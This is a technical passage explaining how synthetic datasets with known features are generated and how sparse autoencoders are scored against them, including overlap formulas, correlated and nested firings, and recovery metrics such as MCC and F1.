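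The earlier example of two features that share a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, shows why. Suppose both features are equally important and fire independently with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so errors again occur only when both features fire, and the expected loss is *p*²/3. The alternative is to store only feature 1 and always output the average value of feature 2, which gives an expected loss equal to the variance of feature 2, *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 without it.

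Elhage and colleagues compared formulas of this kind with trained networks and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a more general version for a slightly different network, which has no bias and raises its outputs to an odd power *k* instead of applying a ReLU. The paper measures how much the network reduces the loss compared with always outputting zero. With *D* dimensions and features that fire with probability *p*, the reduction is at most of order *pD* if the features don't overlap or if the output is linear. If the features overlap and are so rare that *p* is below about 1/*D*ᵏ, the best reduction is of order *pD*ᵏ. For ten dimensions and *k* = 3, that is larger by a factor of order 100.

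The trained networks also arranged their features in regular shapes. To detect these, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

$$\dim(i) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is column *i* of *W*, and *u*ᵢ is the same column scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

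The experimenter supplies *x*, so the features of such a network are known and *h* could serve as test data for an autoencoder. But the experimenter has to train a network first and can't set the overlaps directly. Training also gains little in a few hundred dimensions, because random directions are already well spread out.

### Random directions, step by step

The random route takes four steps.

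1. Draw *N* directions in *D* dimensions. For each one, draw *D* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. Every direction is then equally likely.
2. For each sample, decide which features fire. In the simplest version, feature *i* fires with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. Write *z*ᵢ = 1 if it fires and *z*ᵢ = 0 if not.
3. Draw a magnitude for each feature that fires. This is its coefficient *c*ᵢ, and all other coefficients are zero.
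4. Add up the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, and add the constant offset *b* if there is one.

The directions stay fixed for the whole dataset, while steps 2 to 4 run again for every sample.

This recipe is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their version as an extension of the Bernoulli–Gaussian model from dictionary learning, and cite work from 2010 by Gribonval and Schnass on when minimising an L1 norm identifies the dictionary behind a set of data. "Bernoulli" refers to the coin flip in step 2 and "Gaussian" to the normal distribution of the magnitudes in step 3. Coefficients in the classical model can be negative, but generators for sparse autoencoders usually keep them at or above zero because the latents can't be negative either.

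In 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used the recipe to test whether a sparse autoencoder could find known features at all. They drew 512 directions in 256 dimensions, had five features active on average, and drew each magnitude uniformly between 0 and 1. All their features therefore had the same scale, which nothing guarantees in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead give each feature its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

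$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The ReLU rarely changes the sampled magnitude when σᵢ is small compared with μᵢ. But when μᵢ = 5 and σᵢ = 10, it sets 31% of the magnitudes to zero. The feature still counts as firing in those samples but adds nothing to the activation.

### Interference with three features

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty that this data poses. Let their directions be 120° apart, the triangle from the toy model:

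$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Suppose that feature 1 fires with coefficient 2, feature 2 with coefficient 1, and feature 3 not at all. The activation is

$$a = 2\,d_1 + 1\,d_2 + 0\,d_3 = (1.5,\,0.87)$$

The simplest way to read a feature is to project the activation onto its direction, which means taking the dot product of the two. The three readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, while the true coefficients are 2, 1 and 0. Feature 2 has disappeared, because feature 1 contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1 to its reading and cancels it exactly. Without an offset, the general formula is

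$$d_i \cdot a = c_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

and the sum on the right is the interference.

A ReLU corrects feature 3's reading from −1.5 to 0, but it can't recover feature 2's coefficient. If feature 1 had fired alone, the readings would have been 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU would have recovered all three coefficients.

The activation still contains enough information to find feature 2. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. For example, the coefficients (2, 1, 0), (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 1) all produce the same activation. Of all the solutions without negative coefficients, only (2, 1, 0) contains a zero, so a search for the sparsest non-negative solution would find feature 2 even though the projections fail to. This is a small example of the gap between linear and non-linear decoding that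 Garg and colleagues measured.

### How much random directions overlap

Overlaps are much smaller in hundreds of dimensions. The typical cosine of 1/√*D* from the previous section is 0.036 for *D* = 768. But a feature with thousands of neighbours will have a few that are unusually close. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averaging over the features:

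$$\rho_{\mathrm{mm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \ne i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

For random directions, the distribution of this largest cosine has an exact formula. The squared cosine of two random directions follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*D* − 1)/2. If *F*_D is its cumulative distribution function, then

$$P\Big(\max_{j \ne i} |d_i \cdot d_j| \le x\Big) = \big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{N-1}$$

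For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions this gives an average of about 0.15, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

They also print an approximation, √(ln *N* / *D*), which gives only 0.11 for the same numbers. It seems to lack a factor of 2. The cosine is roughly normal with variance 1/*D*, so the chance that its absolute value exceeds *t* falls off roughly as exp(−*Dt*²/2). The largest of *N* such values should lie near the point where *N* exp(−*Dt*²/2) = 1. Solving for *t* gives

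$$\rho_{\mathrm{mm}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

which comes to 0.16. This is slightly too high, because the argument ignores a slowly changing factor in front of the exponential, but much closer to the exact value. Another number in the same paper supports the correction. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the overlap of 10¹³ features drops below 0.1 at about 6,000 dimensions. The corrected formula gives 0.10 there, and the printed one 0.07.

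Overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Multiplying the features by 100 raises the approximate overlap from 0.16 to 0.19, while doubling the dimensions lowers it from 0.16 to 0.11. A billion features in 2,000 dimensions, about the width of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, would overlap by about 0.14. A synthetic dataset with only a few thousand features can match that overlap if it has fewer dimensions.

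However, the closest neighbour is inactive in most samples. The error in a reading usually comes from the sum of many small overlaps with the features that are active. If *k* other features are active with coefficients of 1, their contributions to the reading have random signs and add up to a typical size of √(*k*/*D*). For 30 active features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.2, compared with a true coefficient of 1.

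An experimenter can try to reduce the overlaps before generating any samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ortho}} = \sum_{i \ne j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (\|d_i\| - 1)^2$$

The first term pushes the directions apart and the second keeps their lengths near 1. When there are many more features than dimensions, the procedure can reduce the overlap between directions only slightly. The average squared cosine between random directions is 1/*D*, and no arrangement of *N* unit vectors can bring it below (*N* − *D*)/(*D*(*N* − 1)). This limit is 95% of the random value for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but 53% for 20 features in ten dimensions, so the procedure is more useful in small datasets.

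Careful placement might reduce the largest overlaps more than the average. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that, for any fixed power *k* and large enough *D*, one can place *D*ᵏ directions so that no pair has an absolute cosine above a constant times 1/√*D*. Random directions exceed this by a factor that grows with the square root of log *D*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, state that even optimally placed directions would have essentially the same ρ_mm as random ones. The arrangement in the proof comes from the theory of finite fields, and a few steps of gradient descent are unlikely to find it, so random directions remain a reasonable default in practice.

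### Unequal frequencies

In the simplest datasets, every feature fires equally often, which is surely not true of real features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that unequal frequencies affect training, since very rare features are hard to learn and very common ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

The Conjecture generator makes the firing probability decay exponentially with the feature's index. It then multiplies all the probabilities by one number, chosen so that five features are active on average. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this design and wrote the decay as

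$$p_j = \frac{\lambda^j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda^k}$$

These values sum to 1, so they are weights for choosing which features fire rather than firing probabilities. With λ = 0.99, the weight halves every 69 features, so the first of 512 features has about 170 times the weight of the last.

Exponential decay is too steep for large datasets. With the same λ, the 2,000th feature would be roughly 500 million times rarer than the first and would practically never fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a Zipfian distribution instead, in which the probability falls as a power of the feature's rank:

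$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Each feature's frequency is set by a power law in its rank, with exponent α, and then scaled to lie between a chosen minimum and maximum. With α = 0.5, the unscaled value halves each time the rank quadruples, so before scaling the 16,384th feature is 1/128 as frequent as the first. The stated reason for using a power law is that word and concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws.

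### Features that fire together

Independent coin flips can't represent features that tend to occur together, such as "legal document" and "formal tone". The Conjecture team tried to add such correlations by drawing one sample from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix. They converted each entry to a number between 0 and 1 with the normal cumulative distribution function, applied the exponential decay and the rescaling, and used the results as firing probabilities.

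But a single draw produces a fixed list of probabilities. Although related features may end up with similar probabilities, each feature still fires independently of the others in every sample.

To correlate the firings themselves, the generator needs a new correlated draw for every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this with a method that statisticians call a Gaussian copula. For each sample they draw a vector *g* with one entry per feature, where each entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and the matrix Σ holds the correlations. Feature *i* fires if its entry exceeds a threshold:

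$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if } g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A feature with a firing probability of 0.05 has a threshold of 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases. The thresholds set how often each feature fires and Σ sets which features fire together, so the experimenter can change one without affecting the other.

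Thresholding weakens the correlations. Suppose two features each fire in 5% of samples. If they are independent, both fire in 0.25% of samples. If their entries in *g* have a correlation of 0.5, both fire in about 1.2% of samples, nearly five times as often, but the correlation between their firings is only about 0.2. Negative correlations have even less effect on rare features, since the share of samples in which both fire can fall only from 0.25% to zero.

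A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features has about 268 million entries, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build Σ from a much smaller matrix *F* with *N* rows and *r* columns:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta), \qquad F_{ij} \sim s \cdot \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{r} F_{ij}^2$$

The last equation makes every variance equal to 1. If some δᵢ would fall below 0.01, they shrink *F* until none does. To draw a sample, they compute

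$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta$$

where ε contains *r* independent normal numbers, η contains *N*, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each of the *r* numbers in ε works like a hidden topic. A high value makes some features more likely to fire in that sample and others less likely, depending on their entries in *F*. The numbers in η are separate noise for each feature. With *r* = 25, the matrix *F* has about 410,000 entries.

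The scale *s* controls the strength of the correlations. The correlation between two features is the dot product of their rows in *F*, which typically has a magnitude of *s*²√*r*. With the standard values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 25, this is 0.05, so most of the correlations from this step are weak. If two features each fire in 5% of samples and have a positive correlation of this size, they fire together in about 0.31% of samples, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

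Marks and colleagues used a simpler method. They divide the features into groups, pick one group at random for each sample, and choose *K* active features from it, so features in the same group tend to fire together. However, their data may not have followed this description. With *K* = 3, it would produce three active features per sample, but they report 36, which is the number they would get by choosing three from each of their 12 groups. In that case, features in the same group would fire together less often than independent features do, because exactly three of them would be active in every sample.

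### Features nested in other features

Some features imply others. A golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, so an activation that contains "golden retriever" should also contain "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange features in trees and, after the first draw of firings and magnitudes, set a child's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is silent:

$$c_{\text{child}} \leftarrow c_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{\text{parent}} > 0]$$

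The symbol **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A child now never fires without its parent, which is a much stronger dependence than the correlations above.

Because a child feature can fire only when its parent does, it fires less often than its sampling probability. If a child should fire in 5% of samples and its parent fires in 20%, sampling the child at 5% would leave it active in only 1%. The generator therefore divides the child's intended rate by its parent's and samples the child at 0.05/0.20 = 25%, so that it fires in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of samples. In the copula, this lowers the child's threshold from 1.645 to 0.674. A grandchild needs a correction only for its immediate parent, whose own rate is already correct. For example, a grandchild under this child that should fire in 1% of all samples is sampled at 0.01/0.05 = 20%.

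This works only if a child's target is no higher than its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ensure this by placing the most frequent features at the top of the trees and working down level by level.

Siblings can also exclude each other, since a single animal is not both a dog and a bird. When several mutually exclusive siblings would fire in the same sample, the generator keeps one at random and silences the others. This again lowers their frequencies, so the generator multiplies the sampling probability of child *i* by a second factor:

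$$\gamma_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}$$

The sum is the expected number of competing siblings when the parent is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate, and its error can go in either direction. For example, if two mutually exclusive children should each fire in 5% of samples under a parent that fires in 20%, the factor is 1.25, which raises each child's sampling probability from 25% to 31.25%. If the siblings are otherwise independent, each fires in about 5.3% of samples, slightly above the target, because a child that has a competitor is still kept half the time. With four such children, the factor is 1.75 and each fires in about 4.5% of samples, below the target. Their targets add up to the parent's 20%, so one of the four would have to fire every time the parent does. If the targets added up to more than the parent's rate, no correction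 could meet them all.

The last optional step links the magnitudes. Without it, a child's magnitude doesn't depend on how strongly its parent fires. To make "golden retriever" stronger when "dog" is stronger, the generator divides the parent's coefficient by the parent's mean magnitude *m* and multiplies the child's coefficient by the result:

$$c'_{\text{child}} = \frac{c_{\text{parent}}}{m}\; c_{\text{child}}$$

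If the parent has a mean magnitude of 5 and fires at 6 in this sample, the generator scales a child drawn at 4 by 6/5, to 4.8. The scaling averages out over many samples, so the child's mean magnitude stays roughly the same. The generator first silences children without an active parent, then resolves conflicts between siblings, and finally scales the magnitudes.

These steps add little computation because the program stores the trees in a form that lets it process only the active features. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated about 300,000 samples per second with 16,384 features, or 100 million in roughly five minutes. With a million features, they generated 7,000 per second, and 100 million took about four hours.

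### Directions that ignore the firings

The steps that make the firings more realistic don't change the directions. The generator draws the direction for "golden retriever" independently of the one for "dog", so the two are no more likely to be close than any other pair, even though "golden retriever" fires only when "dog" does. How often a feature fires also has no effect on how far its direction is from the others.

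The trained toy networks behaved differently. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of samples, and varied how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions.

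Real language models probably have some structure of this kind too, given the correlations between feature directions and human ratings of word meaning described in the previous section. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't try to model feature geometry beyond the overlap from superposition. In their data, the angle between two features therefore doesn't indicate whether they are related, and an autoencoder can learn which features are related only from which ones fire together.

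## How is an autoencoder scored against known features?

Scoring an autoencoder against known features can mean comparing directions, firings or coefficients. Most measures compare only one of these, so an autoencoder can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

In the formulas below, *d*ᵢ are the *N* true directions and *w*ⱼ are the *L* decoder columns. All have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine.

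### Comparing directions

The simplest measure finds the latent closest to each feature and averages the cosines. This is the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; d_i \cdot w_j$$

In 2022, the Conjecture team scored each feature by its cosine similarity to the closest latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) computes the same similarity but counts how many features exceed 0.8 instead of relying on the average.

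Under MMCS, one latent can be the closest match for several features. Adding latents can raise the score but never lower it, even if they point in random directions.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) removes the first problem by pairing features and latents one to one:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |d_i \cdot w_j|$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the largest total cosine similarity, which can differ from the set found by taking the best pair first. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two features, and latent B has 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing A with the first feature leaves B with the second, for an average of 0.45. Pairing A with the second feature and B with the first gives 0.65, which is the MCC.

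MCC divides by the smaller of *L* and *N*, so unmatched latents or features don't lower it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, builds an artificial autoencoder whose 4,096 latents point exactly along the first 4,096 of 16,384 features. Its MCC is 1, although 12,288 features have no latent. Its MMCS would be about 0.35, because the cosine between a missing feature and its closest latent would typically be about 0.14. MCC therefore measures the quality of the latents an autoencoder has, while MMCS also depends on how many features it covers.

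The two formulas also treat signs differently. A latent that points exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match in MCC but has a cosine of −1 in the MMCS formula above. Some researchers take absolute values in both.

A third measure, uniqueness, checks whether several latents duplicate one another. Each latent *j* has a closest feature *i*\*(*j*), and uniqueness is the number of different features on that list divided by the number of latents:

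$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\big|\{\,i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,L\,\}\big|}{L}, \qquad i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |d_i \cdot w_j|$$

A low uniqueness score shows duplication, but a high score means little by itself because the formula ignores how close each match is. If 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, and each of 16,384 features was equally likely to be a latent's closest match, uniqueness would still be about 0.88.

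### Comparing firings

MCC, MMCS and uniqueness use only the decoder, so they can't show whether a latent fires at the right times. To test that, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Over many samples, they count true positives (TP, both fire), false positives (FP, only the latent fires) and false negatives (FN, only the feature fires):

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

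Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 10,000 samples and its latent fires in 120, of which 80 contain the feature. Precision is 80/120 = 0.67, recall is 80/100 = 0.80, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.73. Accuracy is a poor measure for sparse features because a latent that never fired would score 99%, close to this latent's 99.4%.

The reported score is the average over latents, so two latents that detect the same feature both count in full, and a feature that is no latent's closest match is left out. F1 also ignores the size of a latent's value, since any value above zero counts as firing. An autoencoder that halved every coefficient would have the same MCC and F1 as one that got every coefficient right.

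MCC and F1 can also rank settings differently. When Chanin compared autoencoders trained at different L0 levels, MCC stayed high at high L0, but F1 fell for most designs once L0 passed a certain point. Extra active latents raise recall but lower precision, and MCC measures neither.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance compares the autoencoder's squared error with that of always outputting the average activation:

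$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\mathbb{E}[a]\|^2}$$

Explained variance measures how closely an autoencoder's output matches its input. A perfect copy scores 1, and always outputting the average input scores 0. This is the only measure in this section that doesn't require the true features, so researchers can also compute it on real language models. With synthetic data, they can check whether it rises and falls with how well the autoencoder recovers the true features.

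An autoencoder often explains much of the variance without recovering many of the known features. One reason is that features contribute very unequally to the variance. A feature that fires in 40% of samples with a coefficient of 5 has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 25 = 6. One that fires in 0.05% of samples with a coefficient of 4 has a variance of 0.008, so missing it leaves 750 times less variance unexplained. But the gap also happens when features fire equally often. In one experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 features did, and a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance although only 3 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8.

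The experimenter also knows how many features are active in an average sample, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call the true L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*. It equals the sum of the features' firing probabilities. If the autoencoder has one latent per feature, its own L0 should be close to the true L0. If it has fewer latents than features, its L0 should be lower, since some of the active features have no latent. A matching L0 doesn't prove that the autoencoder has recovered the features, because the right number of latents can fire in the wrong samples.

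### A small example

In a simple example, two features point along the perpendicular axes *e*₁ and *e*₂, and an autoencoder has two latents. The first latent points halfway between the features, along (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2. The second points along a third axis, *e*₃, along which the data have no component.

Each feature has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the first latent, so MMCS is 0.71. MCC matches each latent to at most one feature, so the other feature is paired with *e*₃ and the score is (0.71 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.35.

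The remaining measures depend on when the features fire. Suppose each feature fires in 5% of samples with a coefficient of 1, and the features fire either always together or independently. The first latent fires whenever at least one feature does, and the second never fires.

| Measure | Always together | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mean F1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
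| Explained variance | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| L0 (true value 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

If the features always fire together, reconstruction is perfect and L0 is half the true value. If they fire independently, L0 is almost exactly right, but the reconstruction misses half of the variance and no latent corresponds to a feature.

The "always together" column also shows a limit of scoring against known features. A single feature along (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 would have produced the same activations, so no method could learn from this data that there were two features. The low MCC is therefore not evidence of a fault in the autoencoder.

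### The score of random directions

With enough latents, some will have a cosine of 0.3 with any given direction by chance, so a match that close doesn't necessarily show partial success. The previous section's formula for the largest of many random cosines gives the level to expect by chance. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the sizes that Korznikov and colleagues used, the best match for a feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.36 on average. If the sign counts, the average best cosine is about 0.35.

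An MMCS of 0.36 in that setting therefore indicates no learning, and 0.5 is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect recovery. Chance is about 0.14 for 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable, even when computed with the same formula.

F1 also has a chance level, which rises with how often the feature fires. A latent that fires in every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's firing probability *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is 0.10 for a feature that fires in 5% of samples and 0.57 for one that fires in 40%.

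The simplest safeguard is to score an autoencoder with random weights in the same way. Chanin's controls include two of these, one adjusted so that about as many latents fire as in the trained autoencoder. In a third control, he shuffles the decoder columns among the latents. MCC stays exactly the same because the set of directions is unchanged, even though nearly every latent now adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

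Another approach is to count only the features whose best match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8 or 0.9. In 100 dimensions, random latents essentially never reach either value. But both thresholds are conventions, and they allow considerable mixing. A latent made of one feature plus 0.75 times an unrelated, perpendicular one has a cosine of 0.8 with the first. For a cosine of 0.9, the second feature's coefficient can be as high as 0.48. Such a latent may well fire for both features and still count as a match for the first.

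Shi and colleagues point out that a count of features above a threshold and an average over one-to-one pairs are different measures of recovery. A result of "9% recovered" on one dataset therefore can't be ranked against an MCC of 0.7 on another.

### An autoencoder built by hand

A random autoencoder gives a lower reference point for the scores, and an autoencoder built from the known features can give an upper one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a "ground-truth SAE" with one latent per feature. The true directions are both the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, and all offsets are zero. Because their toy features are perpendicular, each latent's activation exactly equals its feature's coefficient, so the error is zero and the SAE's L0 equals the true L0.

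Known features make it possible to check whether an autoencoder with a low loss has recovered them. In one dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the ground-truth SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88 when only five latents could fire on average. An autoencoder trained at the same L0 learned the wrong directions but had an error of 2.73, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one.

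When the directions overlap, this simple construction is imperfect. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, a ground-truth SAE would miss feature 2 because interference cancels its reading. The SAE's MCC would still be 1, because every decoder direction is correct.

Chanin avoids this with the artificial autoencoder described above, which he calls a perfect oracle. It copies the true coefficients of its 4,096 features instead of computing its latents from the activation, so its F1 is 1, as is its MCC. A real encoder may be unable to match it. Its reconstruction is imperfect because it leaves out all the rarer features. It is more useful for testing the measures themselves, since a good measure should not rank trained autoencoders above it.

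### Do matched latents have the right effect?

A latent may match a feature's direction and still be useless for monitoring or changing that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this by intervening on latents in a small trained network.

The network, like those Elhage and colleagues studied, compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature active in 5% of samples. The training loss weighted some features more than others, and the network represented 22 of the 32 and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's eight-dimensional activations. One kept four latents active per sample and did well. The other was deliberately poor and kept 13 active, although only 1.6 features were active per sample on average.

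Bal paired each of the 22 features with the latent that had the largest absolute cosine, and ran two tests on each pair:

- **Ablation:** give the network an input that contains only this feature, set the matched latent to zero, and pass the autoencoder's reconstruction through the network's output stage. The feature's output should fall and the others should barely change.
- **Steering:** start from an input without the feature and force the latent to a fixed value. The feature's output should rise.

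Specificity is the ratio of the change in the intended output to the average change in the others. The median specificity for ablation was 169 in the good autoencoder and zero in the poor one. Across both, the correlation between a pair's cosine and the logarithm of its ablation specificity was 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but with many exceptions.

Most of the exceptions occurred because the latents didn't fire. In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples that contained their feature, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The good autoencoder had two inert latents, both with absolute cosines above 0.9999.

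It is no surprise that 17 out of 22 didn't fire, because most of the 17 were poor matches to begin with. The paper's abstract describes these as features that had passed a recovery threshold of 0.90, and Shi and colleagues repeat this, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17, at 0.92, as above it. Across three training runs at this setting, an average of only 11% of the features passed, which is no better than chance. With 128 random directions in eight dimensions, a feature's best match typically has an absolute cosine of 0.83, and about 11% of features have a best match above 0.90.

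The good autoencoder had two inert latents. In a later run, Bal traced the inert matches to pairs of features that the network had stored in opposite directions. The autoencoder had learned one latent for both features in a pair, and because a latent's value can't be negative, it fired for one feature and never for the other. The matching ignored signs, so the latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both. A latent that can't detect a feature can still be used to steer it. Forcing such a latent to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, raised the second feature's output, with a specificity of 310 in one case.

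More careful scoring would have caught these cases without interventions. Signed cosines would not have matched the latent to the second feature, and one-to-one pairing would have matched it to at most one of the two. Recall for each feature's closest latent would have been zero. Interventions are still useful for latents that do fire, because they show whether changing the latent affects only the intended feature.

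The poor configuration also gave unstable results. In the later run, Bal retrained both autoencoders with settings that made the computation exactly repeatable. The good one again matched all 22 features, with two inert. The poor one matched 18 above 0.90, with only three inert. That share rose from about one feature in ten to four in five, so the earlier figure of 17 shouldn't be treated as a stable rate, although Bal presents the overall finding as unchanged. All five inert matches in this run came from pairs of opposite features. Directions drawn at random in hundreds of dimensions almost never form such pairs, so this failure should be rare in most synthetic datasets.

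This is a single study of a very small network. It tested features only one at a time, and the repeatable version trained each autoencoder only once. Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2. The true concept directions were unknown, so Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from example sentences. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

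## Can a sparse autoencoder recover the features in simple data?

A plain sparse autoencoder can find almost all the feature directions when few features fire at once and none depends on another. It estimates the coefficients less accurately, and part of this weakness can be proved. Some datasets don't contain enough information for any method to identify their features, so this section starts with what can be recovered from the activations in principle.

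### What the data can determine

In the previous section's small example, no method could tell two features that always fired together from their sum. The same is true whenever two such features have coefficients in a fixed ratio. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. Here only the combined direction is identifiable, not the two separate ones, however many samples there are. Every dataset also has two harmless ambiguities, because the features have no natural order and doubling a direction's length while halving its coefficients leaves the data unchanged. Researchers handle these by matching latents to features and setting all lengths to 1.

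Features are easier to identify when they fire in varying combinations. If three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space and two are active in each sample, the samples lie in three planes, and each pair of planes intersects along the axis of one feature. With enough samples, an observer could find the planes and identify the features from the intersections. This works because each feature fires with more than one other feature.

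Sparsity favors the true directions over others that reproduce the data equally well. If two perpendicular features each fire independently in 5% of samples, the true L0 is 0.10. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees and allowing negative coefficients keeps the reconstruction perfect, but a sample with only one feature now needs both directions, so L0 rises to about 0.195. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more general result. If a dictionary has one direction fewer than the true dictionary and still describes every activation exactly, it must use twice as many directions for some activation. The result assumes that each activation is a sum of at most *K* features with non-negative coefficients, and that the matrix of directions is well behaved.

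Classical theorems on dictionary learning generally show that the sparsest dictionary that reproduces the data is the true one, apart from order and scale, if each sample contains few features, the directions don't overlap too much, and the features fire in enough different combinations. They don't guarantee that training will find this dictionary. For sparse autoencoders, Shi and colleagues list both positive and negative results. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that one variant recovers the features of data from a particular generative model. Also in 2025, Cui and colleagues derived formulas for the best solutions in certain settings and found that these solutions match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

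### Reading coefficients when the directions are known

Even when the directions are known, the sparse autoencoder still has to find the coefficients in each activation. If two different combinations of *k* features produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero. The coefficients are therefore unique if every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent. Random directions meet this condition if 2*k* is no larger than the number of dimensions.

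Searching directly for that unique answer is impractical because there are about 290 billion ways to choose five active features out of 512. Basis pursuit instead chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation exactly, which computers can do efficiently. For suitable directions, it needs only on the order of *k* log(*N*/*k*) dimensions for *N* features, the number given earlier for non-linear decoding.

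It is hard to verify that a given set of directions is suitable. Donoho and Elad's easy test uses only the largest absolute cosine μ between any two directions and guarantees recovery when *k* < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the sizes the Conjecture team used, μ is about 0.28. The guarantee then covers at most two active features, but the team's samples had five on average. Conditions that consider many directions at once can certify more active features, as Shi and colleagues note, so failing the simple test doesn't mean recovery is impossible.

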